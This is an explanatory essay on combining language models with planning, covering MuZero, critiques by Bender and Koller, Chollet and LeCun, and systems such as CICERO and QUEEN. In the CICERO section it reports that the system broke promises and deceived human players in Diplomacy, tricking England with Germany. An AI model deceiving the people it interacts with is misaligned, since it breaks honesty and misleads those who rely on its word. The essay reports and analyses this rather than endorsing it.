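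Searching only two steps ahead during training was also enough to produce reasonably strong policies, even in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular tests of planning may not require much planning. However, their Go player was far from superhuman, winning 72% of its games against a program of strong amateur level, so their results may understate the value of deep search at the highest level of play.

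These findings change what the second view should claim. Search seems very important for acquiring planning skill, but in many tasks the trained network can keep most of that skill without searching. This is encouraging for combining both abilities in one network, which would not always need a separate search program. In full-sized Go, however, searching longer still improved play a lot, which shows that the network had not learned everything that search could find.

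Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether planning helps in unfamiliar situations. They trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in the simplified *Pac-Man* and then gave it new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly, and scores dropped sharply beyond 125 passes. Searching with the game's true rules helped more, but scores still levelled off well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. Even a perfect model was not enough, because the search still relied on the network's policy and value estimates, which were fitted to the old mazes.

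### The argument from experience

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, compared MuZero with GPT-3 in a September 2021 online chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with at least human ability across most subjects. An anonymous participant had said that no amount of computing power would make GPT dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaZero and MuZero improve with more computing power. He expected an AGI to look more like MuZero "precisely because GPT-3 doesn't scale".

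Taken literally, the remark looks wrong, because GPT-3 was a product of scaling. Yudkowsky clearly knew this, since earlier in the same chat he said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how fast simple, general systems improve with more computation. He was probably thinking of what happens after training. Elsewhere in the chat he worried about people stealing a finished system and running it "with higher bounds on the for loops", which means letting it repeat its calculations more times. The owner of a trained MuZero can do this by allowing more time for each move. GPT-3 did a fixed amount of computation for each token, so users had no comparable way to get a better answer.

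On that reading, Yudkowsky had identified a real difference between the two systems. A planner that can use extra time can work longer on hard problems than on easy ones, and can go beyond what it learned in training. But the comparison was with GPT-3 as people used it then, and reasoning models now do better with more time to write out their working. Yudkowsky may therefore have been right that thinking time matters, even if he was wrong about which kind of system would provide it.

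The other half of the case is about where the training data comes from. David Silver, one of MuZero's designers, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, discuss this in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human data can make a system competent at many things but is unlikely to make it superhuman, because the data doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made. A system that imitates human reasoning also inherits its errors. They suggest that a system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. To do better, it would need to act in the world, make predictions and find out when they were wrong.

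DeepMind's own systems fit this argument well. AlphaGo, which in 2016 became the first program to defeat people at the highest level of Go, learned partly from human games. Its successors learned without human games, and MuZero then searched without being given the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe each step as removing something that people had supplied, while the range of games grew. Nothing in MuZero's training target depends on how well the best human plays. As long as search can improve on the current policy and the results of games show which positions were good, the next policy can be better than the last.

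A system trained on human data could outdo any one person by combining the best of different people's strengths, so "ceiling" may be too strong a word for the limit that such data sets. But imitation provides no way to tell when a move that nobody has written down is better than the recorded ones. Experience can provide this, but only where the system gets feedback on how well it did.

### How far the argument reaches beyond games

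Board games suit this method unusually well because they have exact rules, a limited number of moves, and a clear final result. It is unclear how much of MuZero's success depends on these conditions.

MuZero partly resolves the objection about rules, since its search does not use them. But its practice games still needed something to enforce the rules, which for board games and Atari was a fast, exact program. The father and his child on their way to the wedding cannot miss ten thousand connections to learn which ones are too tight. MuZero Reanalyze needed only a hundredth as much play as MuZero, but that was still 200 million frames per game, or more than five weeks of continuous play.

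Chance and hidden information cause more problems. MuZero's original dynamics function predicts exactly one next state for each action, so it cannot represent the roll of a die. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random events for later work and said their method did not directly address games such as poker, where players cannot see all the cards. Adding randomness to the model would not be enough. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that, when events are random, the correct values do not always minimize MuZero's value loss, even if its model is perfect. *λ-models* (2023) had reached the same conclusion.

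Suppose, for example, that a coin toss decides a game, with heads a win worth 1 and tails a loss worth 0. During training, the model may simulate heads when the real coin has landed tails. The training loss penalises the network for giving heads a value of 1, although that value is correct. Over many tosses, the network gets the smallest penalty by valuing both results at one half, and a planner using those values could not distinguish winning from losing. This is a fault in one way of training rather than in planning by search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists later versions of MuZero that handle random environments.

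The number of possible moves also limits MuZero in practice. A Go player has at most 362 choices, counting a pass, and an Atari player has 18, so the network can give a probability to each. A stranded traveller has too many options to list, such as ringing the bride to ask for a delay. Later researchers have extended MuZero to more complicated sets of actions, but their methods still need someone to define what counts as an action.

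The lack of a clear score is harder to overcome. *Montezuma's Revenge* has exact rules, few actions and a score on the screen, and MuZero still scored zero. Most planning outside games provides even less feedback. It is easy to check whether the wedding guests arrive by two o'clock, but no score drops because the father had to hurry. A developer could write a formula that subtracts points for this, but would first need to know what matters to the family and how to recognise it. MuZero cannot get that knowledge from a description.

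The objection therefore limits the second view but does not refute it. Trial and search can produce planning far beyond human level where a system can get plenty of practice and success is easy to measure. Some useful work outside games meets those conditions. For example, engineers have used MuZero to help compress video, and an automatic checker can score a mathematical proof or a computer program. Where a system can get little practice, it has to begin with good guesses about new situations. Hamrick and colleagues' results on new mazes suggest that search alone does not provide those guesses.

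## The view that neither kind of system has human-like concepts

Critics who hold this view agree that GPT-3 and MuZero both lack something people have, but disagree about what it is. Their four main arguments rest on different premises, so answering one may not answer the others.

### Causal models, and a game player built on them

Someone trying an unfamiliar video game usually learns to play it sensibly within minutes, which Lake and colleagues attribute to what the player already knows. Even infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing (intuitive physics), and expect other people to have goals and beliefs (intuitive psychology). A child watching someone play can therefore guess that the figure on the screen wants something, and work out which objects are good or bad. People also build new ideas from parts they already have (compositionality).

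The argument has three steps:

1. People learn quickly because they explain what they see with causal models, which also let them imagine what would happen if things were different.
2. Deep networks mostly learn to recognise patterns, and need far more data to do it.
3. So a machine that is to learn and think as people do must build causal models.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, turned these ideas into a working program. EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent, receives a description of the objects in a game, where they are and which of them have interacted. It then repeats four steps:

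1. It considers possible sets of rules for the game. Each is a short program that specifies the kinds of object, what happens when two kinds touch, and how a player wins or loses.
2. It scores each set by Bayes' rule, p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ), where θ is the set of rules, s is what has happened so far and a is the actions taken. Rules that predicted events well become more probable.
3. It simulates the game under the most probable rules and searches for actions that would win, with extra credit for reaching subgoals and for getting closer to them.
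4. If it has never seen two kinds of object touch, it also makes plans to bring them together and find out what happens.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed / levels in game) × (levels completed / steps to completion)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, while one who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores about 0.000003. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 of the 90 games and beat people in roughly two-thirds of them. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning system that does not plan, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22.

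In *Butterflies*, where the player must catch butterflies before they touch all the cocoons, Double DQN learned the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps. It failed to solve the fifth in a million steps because the obstacles were arranged slightly differently. EMPA and the human players had no trouble with the change.

The comparison is lopsided, as Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge. Double DQN starts with no knowledge and acts mostly at random for its first thousand steps, by which time most people have finished. EMPA does not have to learn to see, and it writes its hypotheses in part of a language that designers use to write such games. That language gives EMPA the ideas that objects have kinds and that collisions have effects. Finding the right set of rules is still an achievement, because with ten kinds of object there are more than 10³⁷ possible sets. The study also did not include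 MuZero, which, unlike Double DQN, plans.

EMPA shows how much the right prior knowledge helps, but it doesn't show that a network could never acquire that knowledge. A language model trained on many stories about keys and locked doors starts a new game with some relevant knowledge. Lake and colleagues allow for this reply, saying that their early ingredients matter whether people are born with them or learn them, and they expect future networks to have some of them. They also limit their argument to AI that is meant to resemble human thought, so a superhuman planner with thoroughly alien concepts would not refute it.

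### Words without a world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aim only at language models. They distinguish form, which is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which connects those marks to something outside language. They define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker could use it to communicate. Understanding e means recovering i. A language model's training text contains expressions but not the intentions behind them. They conclude that the model cannot learn how expressions and intentions are paired, however much text it gets.

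They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it gradually learns to predict B's replies very well. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with the kind of praise B used to send. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

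The story seems right that the octopus could not tell a coconut from a mango if shown both. Its other claim, that the octopus could give no useful advice, is much weaker and does not follow from this, because advice is just a string of words. If A and B had spent years discussing bears, sticks and levers, including what they had tried and what had broken, an octopus that had learned the patterns in those messages might well send A good instructions without ever having seen a stick.

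Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But the octopus could also learn rules that cover cases it has never seen. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, although hardly any of those sums appeared in its training text.

Bender and Koller's own example from programming also weakens their argument. They imagine a language model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown what any program does when it runs, and they say it could not learn to execute code. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes tests, which state the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems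 too strict, since a model trained to predict the whole file already lowers its loss by working out the stated output. Ordinary writing contains similar evidence, such as a recipe followed by complaints that the cake sank.

Even if the argument is sound, it applies to GPT-3 but not to most of its successors. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they accept that a system trained on more than strings, such as text paired with photographs, could learn some meaning. Developers now also train language models on pictures, human ratings and rewards for answers that can be checked.

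### What became of the hand-made tests

Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the bear problem. One of its five answers began, "Take one stick and punch the bear, and then run faster to the store." They then asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and it failed all five times. They argued that no pure language model could do this sum. GPT-3, which appeared the same year and was trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition right after seeing some examples.

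In 2020 two sceptics, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, wrote their own questions for GPT-3, emphasising everyday situations. Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Supporters of that approach might cite a purely logical test described in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The probability that artificial general intelligence will be…*. The question was whether, if the moon is made of green cheese and cows chew cud, the moon is made of green cheese. The answer is yes, because the conclusion repeats part of the premise. GPT-3 said no, apparently because the moon is not in fact made of cheese.

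Models tend to stop failing such questions before long. François Chollet, who has criticised the limits of deep learning since 2017, gives an example in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. For some months after its release, ChatGPT said that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. It had evidently learned the answer to the familiar riddle, in which both weigh one kilo. Chollet says developers then patched that question, and that more than 25,000 people work full time on correcting such failures. He adds that small changes to a patched question still cause errors, though this needs rechecking on each new model.

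If Chollet is right about the patching, a later model's correct answer to a published question is weak evidence that the model has the concept, because the question may have been in its training data. A failure by GPT-3 is also weak evidence about later models. The best tests use many new cases, as Mancoridis and colleagues did when they measured whether models that had defined a concept could also use it.

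### Skill that developers buy with data

Chollet's main argument is about what counts as evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ratio of the range of new situations a system can handle to the information it starts with, from both experience and built-in knowledge.

On this definition, skill at a fixed task proves little, because developers can increase it as much as they like with more data or hand-written rules. With nearly unlimited examples, even a program that only looked up the most similar past situation could play a video game at a superhuman level, but it would fail once someone changed the rules slightly. MuZero needed 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which counts heavily against it. A person might master one of those games in an afternoon and could then use some of what they had learned in the next.

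Chollet connects this to concepts through "abstractions", reusable ideas that people take from experience and combine in new ways. An engineer who understands gravity and thrust can land a rocket on the moon within a few attempts, while a network that learned only from example launches might need millions. He thinks a standard deep network stores many abstractions during training but cannot recombine them afterwards.

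Chollet designed a test called ARC-AGI to measure this ability. Each puzzle shows three or four pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects and counting, and each has its own rule. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, developers scaled language models about 50,000-fold, but their scores on the original puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%. Chollet says that people easily score above 95%.

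In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at more than $20,000. Chollet accepted that this was the first sign in AI of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. But he objected to the cost, which made o3's method look more like brute force. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since verified a score of 98% on the original puzzles by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 each.

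This addresses the complaint about running costs but not the rest of the argument. Chollet's ratio also includes everything a system learned beforehand, and a developer could train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. The foundation has responded with harder versions of the test, and the latest, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games.

A more basic reply is that learning efficiently and planning well are different achievements. MuZero learns inefficiently but still plans better at Go than any person, so Chollet's definition cannot rule out that its planning is superhuman. The definition does matter for the strong reading of the question, where a system has to plan in a situation that someone has only described to it. The system then gets no practice in that situation, and skill gained through extensive practice elsewhere is of little use unless it transfers.

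The ratio is also hard to calculate because people inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and nobody knows how many training examples that is equivalent to. ARC-AGI avoids the problem by using only ideas that people are thought to have from birth, but this works less well for a model that has already read much of the internet.

### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now leads AMI Labs, a company that builds alternatives to language models. His best-known argument against them is a short calculation. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. In a slide from a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as

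P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%. The slide's conclusion is that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The arithmetic is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it assumes every token has the same chance of error, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun states the independence assumption explicitly in his September 2025 slides, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

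The result is very different if errors are not independent. Suppose a model never makes mistakes on half of its questions and has an error rate of 2% per token on the rest. Its average rate is still 1%, but about 57% of its 100-token answers will be free of errors, and that share will never fall below 50%, however long the answers get.

Recovery matters even more. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning from the second to the first. If r is the chance of recovering at each step, the probability of being on track settles at

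r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is about 91%, and further length does not reduce it. This formula counts an answer as good if it is on track at the end, even if it contained errors earlier. That standard is reasonable for a reasoning model, which can write "that's wrong" in its chain of thought and try again. It would not suit a surgical robot, because some mistakes are irreversible. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to real systems that have an automatic checker, but reports no results.

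LeCun's more recent slides fit poorly with the original formula. In his April 2026 lecture *World Models*, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clear a dinner table. A proof or program often runs to hundreds of tokens, and one bad step can ruin it. If current systems can produce these, they either make very few errors or recover from many of them, perhaps with the help of repeated attempts. The slides do not include the formula, and base the case against language models on their lack of a world model and of planning.

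### The architecture LeCun proposes

LeCun now objects to language models mainly because they do not search. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no search in a pure LLM" (large language model), because it produces an answer without comparing alternatives. He accepts that some newer systems generate many candidates and use a second network to pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search. He thinks systems should search among abstract representations of the world instead of strings of words.

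His alternative has six modules, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. A configurator sets up the others for the task at hand. They then plan roughly as follows:

1. The perception module turns observations into a representation of the current state, with help from a memory.
2. The actor proposes a series of actions.
3. The world model predicts the representation that would result from each action in turn.
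4. The cost module scores the predicted outcome against the goal and against safety constraints.
5. The system changes the proposed actions to improve the score, and repeats the process until it has a good plan.

For longer tasks, LeCun wants several such models stacked in layers. For a trip from his New York office to Paris, the top layer would set the subgoal of reaching the airport. The layer below would plan how to get a taxi, and a lower one would plan how to get down to the street. Each higher layer would predict further ahead in less detail.

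The design has a good deal in common with MuZero, which also searches with a learned model of abstract states. But MuZero learns which features matter from rewards, and LeCun wants the world model to learn mainly by watching. He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the present and the future of a video into representations, and another, the predictor, tries to get from the first to the second. Training reduces the difference:

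error = D( Pred(Enc(x), a), Enc(y) )

Here x is the present, y is the future, a is any action taken in between, and D measures distance. Because the system predicts Enc(y) rather than every pixel of y, it can leave out unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves. The encoder could reduce the error to zero by giving the same output for everything, so JEPA training also pushes the representations to hold as much information as possible.

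LeCun argues that video can teach things that text cannot. He estimates that a large language model learns from about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, while a four-year-old has received 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a learner can use, and LeCun's own JEPA architecture is designed to discard much of the detail in its input.

LeCun's 2026 lecture presents planning results from a system called LeWorldModel, and robot planning with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on a million hours of video. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he also says such models can detect physically impossible events in videos. These results bear on intuitive physics, one of the abilities Lake and colleagues wanted. They are far from superhuman planning, and even further from the range of subjects people can discuss with a language model. LeCun is nevertheless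 confident, and in the 2026 lecture he dismissed the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS", according to Brown University (2026).

LeCun's design is also prone to compounding errors. His slides describe the world model as running "auto-regressively", so each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Errors in MuZero's learned models grew this way in the tests reported in *What model does MuZero learn?* LeCun's layers might reduce the problem. Both designs also allow mistakes to be corrected along the way. A robot can look at the real world after each action and plan again, and a language model can run its code, read the error message and try again.

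### How the predictions differ

LeCun's formula implies that models will fail more often on long answers than on short ones, even on familiar subjects, while Chollet's argument implies that they will fail on unfamiliar problems even when the answer is short. A 2,000-step routine calculation would test the first prediction, and a five-step puzzle with a new kind of rule would test the second. If a model completed the calculation but failed the puzzle, the result would support Chollet's argument over LeCun's.

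Neither prediction follows from Bender and Koller's argument. It implies that more text alone will never teach a system what its words refer to in the world, but that pictures or feedback from real use could. It would be strong evidence against their argument if a model trained only on text could match descriptions to objects as well as a model also trained on pictures, once both had some way to receive images.

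Lake and colleagues' distinctive prediction is that a system without a causal model will adapt more slowly than a person when a cause changes. If a person with a causal model of a game is told that keys now lock doors instead of opening them, they will change every plan that involves a key. A system that has learned only which actions tend to win should keep collecting keys until it has lost often enough to stop.

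## The view that the two abilities can be joined in one system

MuZero could not take in a sentence such as "keys now lock doors", while GPT-3 could take it in but was poor at working out what to do about it. People who think the two abilities can be joined expect each kind of system to make up for what the other lacks. The language model would supply knowledge of ordinary life, and search would find better plans than the people whose writing the model learned from could.

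### A language model as the planner's world model

Leo Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, proposed a design of this kind less than three months after GPT-3 appeared. Like Branwen, Gao assumed that a network good enough at predicting text must have a model of the world. A program could use that model by describing a situation in words and letting the network continue. Asking outright for the best way to reach a goal would not work well, because the network would have to weigh too many consequences in a single answer. Gao's program would instead run Monte Carlo tree search and put smaller questions to the network:

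1. What could someone do in this situation? The answers replace MuZero's policy.
2. What would happen after each of those actions? The answers replace its dynamics function.
3. How far would the whole series of actions advance the goal? The answers replace its value estimates.

Gao's example goal is to own as many paperclips as possible. One question is how many paperclips you would get by sorting eBay's paperclips by price and spending $100 on the first item. Because the actions are phrases, they can be as broad as finding the cheapest seller. The network would later break the chosen action into smaller steps.

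Gao called this a thought experiment because GPT-3 was not good enough at predicting events. By Gao's own account, even a near-perfect predictor of text would only reproduce what the average person expects to happen. A search also tends to exploit errors in those expectations. If the network correctly rates 99 plans as poor but wrongly rates the hundredth as excellent, the search will choose the hundredth.

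Gao's design also faces the problem MuZero has outside games, which is that real life offers no short list of moves. Gao would have the network write the list, which makes the search manageable but limits it to the actions the network names. If the network leaves out the call to the bride, searching longer will never produce it. A chess program can guard against such gaps because the rules determine every legal move, but nobody can check whether a list of things to do at a railway station is complete.

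By 2023, Google DeepMind planned to join the two abilities in one system. Its head, Demis Hassabis, told Wired that the coming Gemini model would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4* reported that the techniques would include reinforcement learning and tree search. Google had not yet added planning when it launched Gemini that December. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* quotes Hassabis as saying that the company was thinking about it "very heavily" and that people should "watch this space".

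### The cost of imitating a search

In Gao's design, programmers write the search. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Steven Byrnes considered a network that had to learn to search by itself, using Monte Carlo tree search as his example. A chip runs a neural network as vast numbers of parallel multiplications. Byrnes supposed that the network would have to use these multiplications to imitate an ordinary computer that takes one step at a time, and that the imitated computer would then run a search better suited to parallel processing. He guessed that this might take a million times as much computation as a search program written by an engineer.

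Byrnes did not calculate the figure, and he labelled the whole post "very low confidence". After discussion with readers, he narrowed the claim to say that any particular kind of network will be very inefficient at some kinds of processing. In 2023 he added a warning not to assume he still agreed with the post. He also mentioned attaching a separate search program to a network as a way round the problem.

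Byrnes also worried about thinking time. A person who cannot see a camouflaged animal can keep looking, but GPT-3 has to output something once a token has passed through its 96 layers. Chains of thought have weakened this objection, as they did Yudkowsky's, but not the complaint about computation, since every extra token requires another run through the whole network.

Distillation also lets a network benefit from search without imitating it. Byrnes compared this to people remembering the results of earlier deliberation. His argument therefore applies mainly to problems too new for any stored conclusion to fit.

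### CICERO: a dialogue model steered by a planner

Meta's CICERO was the first well-known system to combine language with strategic planning. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, make promises they are free to break, and then reveal their moves at the same time. A player can rarely advance without another's support.

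MuZero's method of learning through self-play does not carry over easily to Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains that a system that practises only against itself can settle on habits that people find incomprehensible. The team had already found that a self-taught program could be superhuman in two-player versions of the game but do badly against several human players, even when the players could not talk to each other. So they trained CICERO's planner through self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour.

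During a negotiation, CICERO repeats these steps:

1. It predicts what each player will do, from the board and from the conversations so far.
2. The planner chooses CICERO's best action given those predictions.
3. The planner passes an "intent" to the dialogue model. This is a list of moves for CICERO and for the player it is addressing. For the other player, it picks the move that helps CICERO most among those the player might plausibly make.
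4. The dialogue model writes possible messages to fit the intent, and filters remove any that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would be strategically harmful.
5. After each message sent or received, CICERO works out its intents again.

The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned from internet text, then from 12.9 million messages in about 40,000 online games. Nobody had recorded which moves the players intended when they wrote those messages, so Bakhtin and colleagues trained another model to infer them. They attached the inferred moves to each message, and the dialogue model learned what people write when they have a given plan. For instance, if the plan is for Italy to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, the model asks Austria for support.

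Experts judged unfiltered messages that the model wrote for 126 situations. When the model had no access to the board or the plan, 62% of its messages fitted the state of the game and 21% were of high quality. When it had access to both, the figures rose to 87% and 37%. CICERO then played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022, scoring more than twice the human average and ranking in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

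Later tests suggest that CICERO owed this success mostly to its planner. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had seven copies of CICERO play each other in 180 games, with three able to send messages. In some games these three could write freely, in others only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. The most useful kind of communication added 0.2 territories compared with random messages, a difference that could be due to chance. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies of one planner can probably predict each other fairly well without talking, so the test may understate how much conversation helps against people. But in about two dozen games with people, CICERO won nearly every time, though it persuaded the other players less often than humans did and they could reliably tell that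 it was a machine.

CICERO's promises were also unreliable. Its developers tried to make it honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which it agreed with Germany to trick England, convinced England that it was protecting the North Sea, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. The design may explain some broken promises, because the planner chose intended moves only for the current turn. A model that imitated human players supplied the moves for later turns, so a promise about next year was a guess at what a person would plan rather than a move the planner had chosen.

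What people say to CICERO changes its predictions and therefore its moves, so it is more than a chatbot bundled with a game engine. But its planner and dialogue model are separate, and the planner passes the dialogue model only a list of moves. Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents, such as a particular tone, but these were harder to infer from human messages and for the planner to choose.

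### Outside search and written search in one network

Schultz and colleagues put the parts of a planner into one network. Their main model, which also has 2.7 billion parameters, reads a board position as text and writes a list of legal moves with a value for each. For chess, the training values came from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and this formula converts it into a chance of winning:

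win % = 50 + 50 × [ 2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1 ]

An advantage of one pawn gives about 59%. The network assigns a probability to each of 64 percentage bands instead of outputting a single percentage, so it can distinguish a safe move from a gamble with the same average value.

The network learned to track the board. On randomly arranged boards unlike those in any normal game, it gave the correct position after a move 99.6% of the time. Almost none of the positions it faced between moves 20 and 50 had appeared in its training data, so it was not simply recalling games.

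In the version with outside search, the search program avoids any branch where the network's output breaks the required format. It also gives every move on the network's list a small chance of being tried, however poor its value looks. More search made the system steadily stronger at chess:

| Passes of tree search per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
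| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Stockfish at full skill, with two seconds per move, had a rating of 3474 in the same tournament. Schultz and colleagues say their system reaches grandmaster level, but they warn that its ratings are inexact because they tied the scale to ratings for blitz, a fast form of chess that the network with search is too slow to play. Search also helped in Connect Four, in Hex (a game of linking opposite sides of a board) and in chess with a shuffled starting position. In Hex, a conventional program had to apply the rules because the network had too little training in tracking the board.

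For written search, Schultz and colleagues trained the network further on a mixture that was 40% search trees in text form. The network is told how many moves to consider at each point and how far ahead to look, and it writes out a tree of that shape. It got the shape right 99.6% of the time. In one example, its first evaluation favoured the wrong move, but after writing out the replies it switched to the only winning one. It played better with larger trees. The largest in these tests looked two steps ahead with four moves at each, only 20 positions beyond the starting one, so the tests do not show whether written search could replace 2,000 passes of outside search.

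These results give some idea of whether Byrnes was right about how much computation a network needs to imitate a search program. A network with 2.7 billion weights does roughly five billion arithmetic operations per token, and writing out a chessboard square by square takes at least 64 tokens. Updating a board therefore takes more than 300 billion operations, compared with perhaps a few hundred in an ordinary program, so Byrnes's factor of a million looks too low for this kind of bookkeeping. But the network evaluates positions well enough that it needs to examine far fewer of them. It played very strong chess while examining 100 to 1,000 positions per move, whereas AlphaZero examined about 10,000 and traditional programs examine up to millions. Imitating a search program in a network can therefore be practical even when it is very inefficient.

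The network was trained only on games, but it has the same architecture as Gemini, and Schultz and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to adding ordinary text. They do point out that, while Stockfish can evaluate chess positions, nobody knows how to build a good value function for conversation in general. Gao's proposal has the same problem.

### QUEEN: a chess network that a language model can consult

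Of the three systems, QUEEN comes closest to joining strong play with ordinary language. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built it from two existing networks. One is a recent version of Leela Chess Zero, which plays at a nearly superhuman level without search but outputs only move probabilities and the chances of a win, draw or loss. The other is SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model with three billion parameters and almost no chess training.

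Sixteen trainable bridges carry information from Leela's layers into the language model's layers. Each bridge changes the language model's activations as follows:

d′ = d + tanh(α) × Attention( Q(d), K(e), V(e) )

d stands for the language model's activations at the token it is processing, and e for Leela's activations, one set for each of the 64 squares. Q, K and V are learned transformations. The bridge compares Q(d) with K(e) for every square, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average V(e) across the squares. A sentence about a threatened king could draw mainly on the squares around the king. α starts at zero, so the bridge adds nothing at first, and its contribution grows gradually during training.

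Bhaskar and colleagues then taught the bridges to read Leela's activations by training them on questions with answers that a program could work out. They left the weights of both original networks unchanged at this point. The questions came in four stages:

| Stage | Example | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces now | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Moves now | Which pieces can check the black king? | 98.97% |
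| Pieces after some moves | After the bishop goes to h4, what is on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
| Moves after some moves | After the pawn goes to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? | 96.07% |

They also gave each piece and each square its own new token, partly because the language model's existing representations of "bishop" and "knight" carried meanings from outside chess. This probably made the chess more reliable, but it also removed one of the links between chess and the rest of the model's vocabulary.

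To teach the format of an explanation, they trained the model on about 8,400 examples by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They then distilled search into the model over seven rounds:

1. The current model analyses a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish judges all three to be mistakes, its own best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The model analyses each of the three positions that follow.
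3. If one of those analyses recommends a mistake, the procedure starts again from that position, where the model has something simpler to learn.
4. Otherwise, another language model merges the three analyses into one explanation of why the best move is better than the others.
5. If Stockfish confirms that the main line in the merged explanation improves on the model's original one, the explanation becomes training data for the next version.

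MuZero's value for a position depends on the values of the positions that can follow it, and QUEEN's training does something similar with explanations. QUEEN's training also uses Gao's idea of having a language model name the options, in this case three. When all three are bad, Stockfish supplies a good one, but outside games there is usually nothing that can supply one.

QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 before the first round to 2697 after the last. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201, both with high reasoning effort. The scale follows blitz ratings on the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730, so QUEEN is about as strong as a typical grandmaster but not superhuman. Each estimate comes from only 32 games against chess programs, which leaves an uncertainty of up to about 160 points either way. QUEEN's lead over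 the general models is far larger than that, but its drop from 2539 to 2434 after the fifth round could easily be chance.

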